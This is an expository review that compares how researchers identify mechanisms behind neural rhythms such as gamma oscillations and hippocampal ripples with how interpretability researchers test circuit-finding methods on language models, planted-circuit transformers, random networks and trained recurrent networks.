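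Inhibitory cells that contain somatostatin were involved as well as PV cells. With a strong laser, silencing PV cells cut gamma power to 57%, but silencing somatostatin cells eventually cut it to 35% and often stopped the rhythm. Weaker light on the somatostatin cells raised the frequency from about 38 to 43 Hz. Driving the somatostatin cells produced a faster gamma rhythm that needed both excitation and inhibition, though the light also caused some unintended excitation in those slices. A PING or ING model with a single inhibitory population leaves out the different roles of these two cell types.

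In the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, the evidence for ING is stronger. Williams, Vedururu Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spiking Interneurons Autonomously Generate Fast Gamma Oscillations*, stimulated slices with light that rose and fell eight times per second, like theta. The light directly drove excitatory cells and some inhibitory cells. The researchers then blocked fast excitation and measured inhibitory currents in single cells.

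The drug abolished the gamma-frequency excitation of the inhibitory cells. Gamma-frequency inhibition continued, but its total power in the excitatory cells fell to roughly 40% of the original level. In a separate experiment, shining light on the PV cells alone also produced fast gamma. The blocking test is fairly clean here because light replaced the drive that the inhibitory cells lost to the drug.

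However, a rhythm that survives the drug may not be the original one. If PING sets the timing in the intact tissue, blocking it could let ING take over. A change in frequency would suggest that this had happened. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, weak excitation of the inhibitory cells gave an ING rhythm at 100 to 140 Hz, and strong excitation gave a PING rhythm at 60 to 100 Hz. Blocking excitation should therefore speed gamma up if PING had set the timing, but change it little if ING had.

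The slices did both. Among the stellate cells, one of the two main excitatory types, the median change in frequency was zero, but the middle half of the changes ranged from a fall of 18 Hz to a rise of 31 Hz. On average, power fell in the 60–100 Hz band but not in the 100–140 Hz band. Williams and colleagues suggest that the tissue can produce fast gamma in several ways, which is the kind of degeneracy Prinz and colleagues found in their lobster models.

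Simulations do not settle how the mechanisms would interact. *Cooperation and competition of gamma oscillation mechanisms* (Viriyopase, Memmesheimer and Gielen, 2016) found that the faster mechanism takes over and suppresses the other. That seems to conflict with Williams and colleagues' model, in which strong excitation replaces a fast ING rhythm with a slower PING one. The outcome probably depends on details of the cells and their drive.

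Inconsistent labels have added to the confusion. In 2013, Hugh Pastoll and colleagues reported that gamma in the entorhinal cortex came from feedback inhibition, without excitatory cells exciting one another. *Theta-Nested Gamma Oscillations in Next Generation Neural Mass Models* classes this as ING. Williams and colleagues cite the same experiments as consistent with PING, because blocking excitation greatly weakened the rhythm. The second reading is better, because spiking models can produce PING without connections among the excitatory cells.

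Overall, the evidence favours PING in CA3 and a mixture in the entorhinal cortex. *Distinct cell-type contributions and network topography of theta-nested gamma oscillations* reports that entorhinal gamma also emerges when light drives mainly the excitatory cells, so the mechanism may depend on which cells receive the most drive as well as on the region. Experimenters choose the drive in a slice, and nobody knows how closely it matches the drive these cells receive in a moving animal.

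### Two accounts of hippocampal ripples

When an animal rests or sleeps deeply, the hippocampus produces sharp wave-ripples, bursts of activity that last 50 to 100 ms and probably help consolidate memories. In each burst, CA3 sends a large, slow wave of excitation to CA1, accompanied by a ripple of about 140 to 220 Hz. Modellers agree that inhibitory cells fire in time with the ripple but disagree about what sets its frequency.

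In excitation-first models, the pyramidal cells set the rhythm's frequency. Some assume that gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) connect the cells' axons, so that a spike can jump from one axon to another and travel back to the cell body. Others assume that a pyramidal cell's dendrites respond especially strongly to inputs that arrive together, so that synchronous volleys of spikes pass from one group of cells to the next. In both cases, the frequency depends on how long spikes take to travel between pyramidal cells.

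In inhibition-first models, the wave of excitation drives a network of inhibitory cells, which produces the ripple and imposes it on the pyramidal cells. This is close to ING, except that the drive lasts only a fraction of a second.

*Hippocampal CA1 Ripples as Inhibitory Transients* reports that blocking fast inhibition abolishes ripples, and that mice bred without gap junctions still have ripples at about the normal frequency. The mice are evidence against the axonal model but not the dendritic one, provided they lacked the type of gap junction the axonal model needs. Blocking inhibition can do more than remove a rhythm. When Antonoudiou and colleagues blocked it in some of their CA3 slices, light triggered epilepsy-like bursts, so the loss of a normal rhythm after such a drug may be weak evidence of what paced it.

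According to *A developmental increase of inhibition promotes the emergence of hippocampal ripples*, ripples emerge during development as inhibition onto pyramidal cells grows stronger, and strengthening inhibition in a model has the same effect. This supports a causal role for inhibition, but pyramidal cells could still pace the ripples. Both mechanisms might also operate together, since Donoso, Chenkov and Kempter (2013) described them as not mutually exclusive in *Modeling ripple oscillations in the hippocampus*.

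### Why a ripple slows down

Most comparisons of the models have used the average frequency and duration of ripples. Schieferstein, Schwalger and colleagues (2024), in *Intra-ripple frequency accommodation in an inhibitory network model for hippocampal ripple oscillations*, looked instead at how the frequency changes within a single ripple. In recordings, it typically falls by about 10 to 60 Hz over 20 to 100 ms, though the size of the fall is a rough estimate they read off published graphs. Other groups have seen this fall in living animals and in slices, and in different species and brain states.

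The fall mainly separates two kinds of inhibition-first model. In the feedback model, inhibitory cells inhibit one another strongly, and the ripple continues as long as the drive is strong enough. In the perturbation model, the inhibitory cells are weakly connected. A sudden increase in drive makes them fire together, and the rhythm dies out as their firing gradually desynchronizes.

José Donoso and colleagues showed in 2018 that a detailed simulation of the feedback model reproduces the fall. To find out why, Schieferstein and colleagues stripped the model down to 10,000 identical inhibitory cells, each connected to all the others. Their explanation follows the average voltage of these cells through a cycle:

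1. Excitation raises the average voltage until many cells fire.
2. After a delay of 1.2 ms, the resulting inhibition pushes the voltage down. Stronger drive causes more spikes, so it produces a deeper dip.
3. The voltage climbs back from the bottom of the dip, and the next cycle begins.

The period is the length of the climb plus the delay. A climb of 4 ms gives a frequency of about 192 Hz, 3.5 ms gives 213 Hz, and 4.5 ms gives 175 Hz.

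While the drive is increasing, each climb starts from a dip that a weaker drive produced. That dip is shallower than the present drive would produce, so the climb is short and the frequency is high. While the drive is decreasing, each climb starts from a deeper dip, so it takes longer and the frequency is low. The ripple therefore slows down even when the drive rises and falls symmetrically.

In simulations with the fastest change in drive, the frequency fell by about 3.0 Hz per millisecond. Halving the speed of the change reduced this to 0.7, and halving it again reduced it to 0.3. These rates are within the recorded range of about 0.1 to 3 Hz per millisecond, although the fastest is at the upper end.

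The perturbation model gives a different result because every cell fires in every cycle, at a rate that the drive sets directly. If the drive rises and falls symmetrically, so does the frequency. The rhythm is also strongest early, when its frequency is rising, so in a recording it should appear to speed up.

The perturbation model could still produce a fall if the drive jumped and then declined, or if the inhibitory cells adapted strongly. Neither seems likely, because the excitatory currents measured during ripples take time to rise and PV cells in CA1 do not adapt strongly. Schieferstein and colleagues therefore have a good case for the feedback model over the perturbation model.

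The excitation-first models have not been ruled out. Spikes might travel more slowly between pyramidal cells as an event goes on, perhaps because prolonged excitation makes the spikes smaller, and this would also lower the frequency. No one had worked out whether the slowing would be large enough to explain the fall in frequency, so the fall does not yet count against those models.

Schieferstein and colleagues propose controlling the drive directly. In one experiment, light on the PV cells would brighten and dim at different speeds, and the fall in frequency should shrink as the changes become slower. In another, the light would switch on abruptly and stay constant, and the frequency of the inhibitory cells' rhythm should not fall. Constant light would also test the main difference between the two inhibition-first models. The feedback model predicts a ripple that lasts as long as the light,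 while the perturbation model predicts one that fades.

Other groups have already used abrupt light on CA1 pyramidal cells, and the ripples slowed down. This does not contradict the prediction, because the pyramidal cells' firing ramped up and down and so probably gave the inhibitory cells a changing drive. The experiment therefore tests the prediction only if the light acts on the inhibitory cells alone.

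### Why average frequency rarely decides

How much an observation helps us choose between rival models depends on how differently they predict it. Suppose two models are equally plausible, and one gives an observation a probability of 90% and the other 30%. Making that observation leaves the first model three times as probable as the second. If both gave it 90%, they would remain equally plausible, even though both predicted it well.

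Average frequency is usually of the second kind. Each model contains at least one poorly known delay or time constant that sets the frequency, and modellers choose values that put the frequency in the right band. The inhibitory delay sets the frequency in the feedback model of ripples, and the travel time between pyramidal cells sets it in the excitation-first models. The decay time of inhibition also set the frequency in Bos and colleagues' calculation for ING.

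Changes in average frequency can be just as ambiguous. In Schieferstein and colleagues' simplified model, stronger constant drive slows the ripple. If cells cannot spike again immediately, or if the synapses are more realistic, the frequency can instead rise with the drive, or rise over one range and fall over another. These are all versions of the same feedback model, so an experimenter who measured only how frequency changes with drive could reject the model because of a minor detail.

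The carry-over from one cycle to the next survived these changes. It lowered the frequency in nearly every version, except when a network that speeds up with drive received input that peaked very late. A prediction is a better test if it follows from the mechanism across many versions of a model, because a failure then counts against the mechanism and not just one choice of settings.

Tests that use transients and perturbations also have a weakness, because their interpretation depends on the input. The perturbation model of ripples remains viable if the drive has the right shape, and ING persists after the loss of excitation only if something else drives the inhibitory cells. The best experiments therefore measure or control the drive as well as the response.

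### How language models add

A dispute about arithmetic in language models has a similar structure. Many models can add two numbers in a single step, without writing out any working, and researchers have proposed two explanations.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models add using a version of the Clock, the method of adding angles that researchers had proposed for modular addition. On their account, a model represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with angles on one or more circles. The position along the line gives the number's rough size. The angle on a circle that repeats every ten numbers would give its last digit, so 7 and 17 would have the same angle. The model combines the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, then reads off the answer. In one model, they locate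 the combining step in the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 and the reading step mainly in the MLPs of layers 19 to 27.

The paper's main evidence for the Clock is that a helix for the sum describes the model's activity well at the position where it predicts the answer. At some layers, this helix fits better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions, even though it has only nine parameters. The researchers also replaced the activity of individual layers to find which most affected the answer. All three models they examined had a helix for the sum, which they consider compelling evidence that all three use the Clock.

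That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A helix for the sum shows how a model represents the answer, but a model could produce the same helix without adding any angles. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza was also about whether a model's representations reveal the algorithm it uses.

Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), started from individual neurons. They found a small set of neurons that matter for arithmetic. Each responds to a simple pattern in the numbers or their result and promotes answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes "5", "005" and "05", and they classified it partly as a detector of results from 4 to 6. Many such neurons together can favour the right answer, though none can do the sum alone. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics and found that it accounts for most of the tested models'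 accuracy.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to position along a helix will look like it detects a range of numbers, and one that responds to the angle on a circle of ten will look like it detects last digits. So the helix may describe activity across many neurons, and the heuristics may describe what single neurons do with it. The accounts conflict over how the model gets from the two numbers to the sum. Under the Clock, the same rotation works for every pair of numbers, whereas under the bag of heuristics, different pairs depend on different collections of neurons.

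Later work has found elements of both accounts. Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, using features that respond when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Separating size from last digit fits the helix, but a feature specific to one pair of digits looks more like an entry in a table than a rotation. The original dispute was about different models, so this result cannot show which account is right for them.

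Errors after an intervention would be more useful than accuracy for separating these accounts. Both accounts are meant to explain correct answers, so accuracy is as uninformative here as average frequency is for ripples. Researchers could, for example, silence the neurons that detect results between 40 and 60 and compare the errors on sums inside and outside that range. If each heuristic works separately, errors should increase on 24 + 31 but not on 12 + 13. If the neurons belong to a rotation that every sum uses, errors should increase on both.

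But disabling neurons that only read the finished helix could also cause damage confined to one range, even if the model had calculated the sum by rotation. The test would therefore have to target the layers that build the helix for the sum, where the two accounts differ.

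## Testing the methods on systems already understood

In the disputes over gamma, ripples and arithmetic, researchers have no known correct answer to check against, so a method could regularly identify the wrong mechanism for years without anyone noticing. They can look for such failures by testing the method on a system whose workings they already know.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

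In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari game console. They could simulate the state of all 3,510 transistors because others had already photographed the chip and worked out its wiring. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on.

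They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example), and fetches the next one. Computer science students learn how each step works, down to the adders and the transistors inside them.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They report that 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.) The 186 belong to simple components such as adders, which any program can use, although the usual reasoning would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor that matters only to Donkey Kong probably serves some operation that the other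 games don't need before their first frame. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, but gave almost no information about their causal roles.

The researchers then imitated the local field potential by summing the switching in each region of the chip and smoothing the result. The spectra looked much like those of brains, in that power fell with frequency in a similar way and rhythms differed between regions. Neuroscientists often treat such rhythms as clues to what a region computes or how regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of repetition. A processor repeats a few steps and programs contain loops, so the switching in a region tends to repeat at a frequency that depends on how often the program uses that region. Jonas and Kording note that it would make little sense to model the chip as a set of coupled oscillators.

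The chip does depend on one rhythm, the clock signal that times every step. When the researchers compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, one closely followed the clock. But they recognised it by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Without that list, they would have had no reason to consider this pattern more important than the others.

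Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, did somewhat better. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. However, it missed the influence in the opposite direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated that two independent parts of the decoder communicate.

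### Whether the comparison is fair

Chips and brains differ in obvious ways. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel, and evolution did not arrange them in neat modules. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has a single type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.

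This reply is convincing for the spectra. If a system with one kind of part and no useful regional rhythms can produce brain-like spectra, then such spectra are weak evidence that a brain's rhythms do anything. The reply is less convincing for the lesions. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of a program stored outside the processor, so no set of transistors in the processor could be responsible for the difference. But a theta rhythm in a model of CA1 comes from the simulated cells and their connections. Modellers also usually silence whole cell types, which is more like disabling an entire adder than a single transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces might roughly separate the chip's functions, though they would not call the result understanding.

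Another objection is that Jonas and Kording applied standard analyses without any hypothesis. They largely concede this. They write that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them, and that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running. If the chip only did addition, for example, disabling a transistor that helps produce the third binary digit of the sum would make many answers wrong by exactly 4, which would reveal a good deal about the transistor's role.

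The study is therefore evidence against collecting a lot of data, running the usual analyses and expecting an explanation to emerge. It is only weak evidence against experiments such as the replacement of slow inhibition with fast inhibition in the theta model, which began with two rival ideas about what neurogliaform cells do. Automated searches for circuits in language models usually begin without such ideas, so the evidence applies more directly to them.

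### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, and released a video of this brain controlling a simulated fly. Two weeks later the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton responded with a deliberately absurd model, according to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the nervous system of a nematode worm. Signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body went through random connections to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. Activity then spread through the worm's 302 neurons, whose connections stayed fixed. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this last network, rewarding it when the legs moved like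 those of real flies.

The resulting model walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total, so the model cannot correctly explain how flies walk. All the learning took place in the artificial network, which needed only sufficiently varied activity from the worm's neurons.

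That activity rose and fell with the steps. The researchers attribute the cycles to signals from the moving legs, but someone who saw only these traces might conclude that the worm's neurons generated the walking rhythm. Holding the sensor signals constant would show whether the worm's neurons can also produce a rhythm by themselves.

Realistic output is evidence for a mechanism only to the extent that wrong mechanisms would have failed to produce it. Training weakens this evidence because it adjusts the model until the output is right. If a trained decoder can produce walking from almost any network, then walking is only weak evidence that the network is wired correctly.

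The fly nerve-cord simulation is different because nobody trained it to walk. Stimulating most of its descending neurons produced little or no rhythm, and it correctly predicted that a little-studied type of neuron would move the legs. These results could easily have gone the other way, so they are evidence about the wiring. A trained model can have the same kind of support if it correctly predicts the result of an experiment that played no part in its training.

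The reviewers for *eLife* liked the demonstration, but one asked for a control using either a randomly connected network or the worm's network with its connections shuffled. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's nervous system, but they did not try one. Two other reviewers pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the model might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit. One of these two also suspected that walking is an easy case, because so many different circuits can oscillate, and that visual navigation would be harder to fake.

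The same reviewer asked how someone who didn't already know the model was meaningless could have found out. One way is to replace a component with one that is certainly wrong, retrain the model and check whether it performs worse. If a fly body walks equally well with a fly's wiring, a worm's wiring and random wiring, its walking is not evidence that the fly's wiring is correct.

### Good fits with the wrong dynamics

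Fitting a model to recordings of neurons seems a stricter test than fitting it to behaviour alone, but experimenters can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in simulated circuits, where they could compare the fitted model with the circuit that produced the data.

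The researchers began with two circuits that keep a running total of their input. In one, a pattern of activity excites itself just enough to cancel its decay, so it persists after the input ends. This is called a line attractor because the circuit can rest at any point along a line of states. In the other, each pattern fades quickly but triggers the next in a long chain, which keeps the signal going. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model to the recordings. Both models fit the recordings very well, but both were line attractors. In each model, the slowest pattern to decay lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although the chain circuit has no such slow pattern.

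A circuit of two neurons is enough to see how this happens. Each neuron receives random input, and its activity decays with a time constant of 10 ms. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with strength w, and there are no other connections. Suppose we record only neuron 1 and fit a model in which it can excite itself with strength a. For a very long recording, the formula that Qian and colleagues derived gives

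a = w²/(2 + w²)

The true value of a is 0, but if w is 2, the fitted value is 0.67. When neuron 2 is active, it stays active for a while and keeps exciting neuron 1. High activity in neuron 1 therefore predicts more excitation. The model has no neuron 2, so the fit attributes this excitation to neuron 1, and the apparent time constant grows from 10 to 30 ms.

An intervention would help where more data would not, because the formula already assumes an endless recording. If we briefly excite neuron 1 directly, the extra activity in the real circuit falls to about 5% of its starting value after 30 ms, whereas the model predicts 37%.

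In nonlinear circuits, the same error can create a false limit cycle. If the fit exaggerates how strongly activity sustains itself, the model's resting state can become unstable, as it does at the Hopf bifurcation in the Wilson–Cowan equations. Qian and colleagues simulated a circuit whose oscillations die away unless noise restarts them. Models fitted to 5% or 10% of its neurons had limit cycles, and the problem appeared with several widely used fitting methods. In a related test, adding 200 neurons to the model to represent the unrecorded ones did not eliminate the exaggeration. Some gamma rhythms may be quasi-cycles, so a limit cycle in a model fitted to a few cortical neurons would be poor evidence that the cortex has one.

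The error does not affect every circuit. The researchers showed that fits to a true line attractor recover it well, even from few neurons. Knowledge of the wiring can also help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. A model with no constraints on its connections largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another, relied instead on false connections within the second group, and wrongly oscillated after a perturbation. For another model, the researchers specified which connections existed between the two groups but not their strengths. This model recovered the pattern of signs and strengths and responded to the perturbation much as the simulated fish did.

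*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests models trained on current and voltage from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a neuron fires. It concludes that even recovering the hidden states does not establish that a model has the right mechanism.

Interpretability researchers can record every unit of a network, so they can avoid the simplest form of this problem. The problem could return if they explain a recurrent network by fitting a model to only a few of its features, because everything they leave out acts like an unrecorded neuron.

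### Transformers with planted algorithms

Researchers can build artificial networks whose workings they already know. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages these marks over the letters so far. The architecture also requires an attention layer and another MLP, which do nothing here. A method for finding circuits should pick out the MLP and attention head that do the calculation and leave out the two idle layers.

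Most of the weights in these networks are zero, and each variable in the program has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often use the same units for several things. A method could succeed on these networks by exploiting their unusual properties.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic test cases by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit. During training they made interchange interventions, copying activity from one run into another, and trained the network to give the answer that the planted algorithm predicted. Parts outside the circuit could still affect the answer, so they also penalised any change in the answer when they altered those parts. The collection has 86 small transformers. The researchers compared the weights of one with those of an ordinary trained network and found similar distributions.

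On the 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues measured how well five methods separated the planted connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, did clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). In earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits that people had found by hand, neither method was clearly better. ACDC did not differ significantly from one of the methods that estimate effects from gradients, but a simpler gradient method did poorly.

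This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every intervention test, and small gradients disadvantage some methods. Methods that rely on gradients did best on the MIB benchmark.

The planted circuits are also less certain to be correct than they seem. Setting the parts of the model outside a planted circuit to their average values did not change the model's answers, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. A planted circuit is known to be correct only for the kinds of intervention that someone has checked.

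### Networks that have learned nothing

A method should also find nothing when there is nothing to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests in that analysis without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand independent tests of noise give about 50 false positives.

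Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for similar errors in probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained network's results were not statistically distinguishable from the random networks' at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, probes did significantly better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers.

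Probes do well on random networks because random layers scramble information about the input without destroying it. The words "excellent" and "awful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network computed it or uses it. The comparison doesn't show that trained networks lack the information. The important result is how much more a probe recovers from a trained network than from a random one.

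In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's initial representations of the place names already explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after random layers. The trained layers did better than random ones, and by the last layer the difference was large compared with the variation among random networks, so the control does not reject every result.

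The test also takes little compute. To get a p-value, one counts the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one, adds 1, and divides by the number of random networks plus 1. If 7 out of 100 score at least as well, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% threshold, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

Other methods need this control too. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. Tests of causal abstraction can match an algorithm to a random network if they allow a flexible enough translation between the two. The equivalent control for a brain simulation would be to shuffle the connections, keeping the number of each type the same, and check whether the same analysis still finds a circuit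 for the rhythm.

### What a method has to show first

Before researchers rely heavily on a method's results for an unknown network, they should check that it recovers planted circuits, correctly identifies which parts are idle, and gives clearly weaker results on random networks. They should fix the method's settings before these tests, because they will have no known correct answers to tune them against on an unknown network.

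These two tests can miss a method that gives the same answer for different mechanisms, as the fitting method did when it identified a chain as a line attractor. That method correctly recovers real line attractors, so it would have passed a benchmark containing only those. A random control might not have caught the error either, since the chain does have structure that sustains a signal. A third test should therefore use pairs of systems with similar output and different known mechanisms, such as the escape and release circuits that Morozova and colleagues built from crab neurons, and require the method to distinguish them.

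Some ties need a wider range of interventions. Méloux and colleagues show how to resolve one in which parts A and B both copy the input and either can turn the output on. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But switching A on while the input is off turns the output on, which wouldn't happen if the circuit contained only B. The same test on B rules out a circuit with only A. A method that can't make such interventions should report all the circuits that remain possible.

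Failure on these tests should count for more than success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. That is reasonable unless the failure comes from a quirk of the test networks, possibly their small gradients. Success is weaker evidence because planted circuits are probably easier to find than natural ones. Each test network is tiny and carries out a single algorithm, which a person or a language model wrote as a short program, so a short description is certain to exist. The training also discourages backup components, which language models do have. If a second component took over whenever the researchers altered the first, the answer would not change as it should under the algorithm, and training would penalise the network.

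None of these transformers contains a feedback loop that could sustain a rhythm, so a method's success on them doesn't show how well it would explain emergent oscillations. A suitable benchmark could consist of simulated networks with PING or ING mechanisms, tuned to the same frequency and similar firing rates. Some could have both mechanisms, with one as a backup. The builders would know which mechanism produced each network's rhythm and could withhold the answer until others had applied their methods.

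## Rhythms and cycles in trained networks, and whether they do any work

Recurrent networks can develop rhythms when they learn a task. Researchers can then ask how a rhythm arises and, by measuring performance on the task, whether it helps the network. These rhythms occur in the activity of the trained network, unlike the oscillations in the weights during training at the edge of stability.

### Fixed points and their eigenvalues

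David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the standard method of analysis in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). A recurrent network computes its next state from its present one, h(t + 1) = F(h(t)), where h lists the activity of every unit. A fixed point is a state h* for which F(h*) = h*. The method finds fixed points by starting from many states that the network visits during its task and adjusting each one to reduce ½|F(h) − h|², a measure of how fast the activity is changing. A state where this measure reaches zero is a fixed point, while one where it stops at a small positive value is a slow point, near which activity changes slowly.

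Researchers then linearise the equations around the fixed point, as in the Wilson–Cowan model, so that each step multiplies a small disturbance by the same matrix. A pair of complex eigenvalues with size r and angle ω rotates the disturbance by ω at each step and multiplies its size by r. If r is 0.98 and ω is 12°, the disturbance goes round once every 30 steps, and each turn is 55% as large as the one before. If r is 1.02, each turn is 81% larger, and a rhythm can start. A negative eigenvalue moves the disturbance to the opposite side of the fixed point at every step.

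Eigenvalues describe activity only near the fixed point. A growing rotation may end on a limit cycle or somewhere else, so researchers have to follow the activity as it moves away from the fixed point. The fixed points also change with the input. *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* describes networks trained on a task with a timed cue. Activity settled onto a limit cycle while the cue was off and moved toward a fixed point when the cue came on. The limit cycles were prominent only in networks that had received preliminary training.

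### Memories stored as the phase of a rhythm

In *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, Pals, Macke and Barak (2024) trained networks of 512 units to remember which of two stimuli they had received. Each network also received a reference rhythm, taken from recordings of the rat hippocampus, and had to produce its own rhythm. The rhythms produced for the two stimuli had to be half a cycle apart.

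Training produced two solutions. In the phase-coding solution, each unit oscillates after either stimulus, but its phase relative to the reference depends on the stimulus. In the rate-coding solution, the stimulus changes the units' average activity and so determines which of them shape the output. Some of these units pass on the reference rhythm and others invert it. Training favoured phase coding when units were penalised for average activity away from zero, or when the network started with oscillating activity.

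Only the phase-coding networks generate a rhythm themselves, so switching off the reference should distinguish the two solutions. A phase-coding network would keep oscillating, while a rate-coding network would settle to rest.

Recording a network's state once per cycle of the reference oscillation turns a limit cycle into a fixed point. This procedure is called a Poincaré map. In a phase-coding network, Pals and colleagues found that activity from many starting states converged on one of two fixed points of the map. The eigenvalues at both points were smaller than 1, so both limit cycles were stable. Each limit cycle stored one memory.

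They then described the network as an oscillator coupled to the reference. If ψ is the phase difference between the two, a simplified version of their description is

ψ′ = −K sin 2ψ − S sin ψ

where K is the strength of the coupling and S is the strength of the stimulus. When S is 0, the network settles at a difference of either zero or half a cycle, depending on where it starts. When S is greater than 2K, only zero is stable, so the stimulus moves the network there from any starting phase. After the stimulus ends, both phases are stable again, but the network stays where it is. A negative S has the same effect for the other memory. The trained networks also had a critical stimulus strength above which only one limit cycle remained stable.

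To test this account, the researchers built a reduced model with one population that generates the rhythm and two that couple it to the reference. Ten networks of 4,096 units built to this design followed paths similar to those of the trained network. However, they had to design the model by hand. When they fitted a statistical description to the trained weights and drew new networks from it, these did not reliably work. The proposed mechanism is therefore sufficient, but the statistical description missed something that the trained networks needed.

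Pals and colleagues also predicted that, in brains, the coupling between two rhythms during a memory task allows more than one stable phase, and that a slow reference rhythm supports these memories only if it is also weak. They did not test either prediction on brain recordings.

Their results do not show that memory tasks make networks oscillate, because this task gave the networks one rhythm and required them to produce another. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) is better evidence of that, because limit cycles appeared in networks that had to delay a response, although nothing in the task was periodic. Whether they appeared depended on the task's structure and the learning rate.

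A rhythm can also suit the structure of a problem. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes networks that receive a series of numbers and keep a running total modulo 3. Some of them stored the total as a phase along a limit cycle. Each number shifted the phase by nearly the same amount whenever it arrived, and the sum of these shifts predicted the final phase. In the ideal case, 1 would shift the phase by a third of a cycle and 2 by two thirds, so 1 followed by 2 would return it to the start, just as 1 + 2 = 0 modulo 3.

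But a network with a limit cycle doesn't necessarily store its memories in that cycle. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), the network held the information in the oscillations that came before the limit cycle and lost it on reaching the cycle.

### An orbit that needs noise

A hidden Markov model switches at random between hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* describes recurrent networks trained to imitate such models with only random numbers as input. The simplest hidden Markov model had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step.

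Without input, the network's activity settled to a single fixed point. Random input drove it around a closed orbit with two slow regions, one for each state. The researchers point out that one might have expected a separate attractor for each state.

The single fixed point is less surprising given the published equation, h(t + 1) = ReLU(Wh(t) + Ux(t)), where x is the random input, W and U are weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The equation has no constant term, so doubling both the state and the input doubles the next state. If the network had a fixed point away from zero when the input was off, every positive multiple of that state would be a fixed point too. The network therefore could not have had a separate attractor for each state, or a limit cycle without input.

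By the same argument, the size of the orbit should be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so quadrupling the variance would double the orbit. The researchers report that the size is proportional to the variance, in which case the orbit would quadruple. Either the published equation leaves out a constant term, or the proportionality is only approximate over the range they tested.

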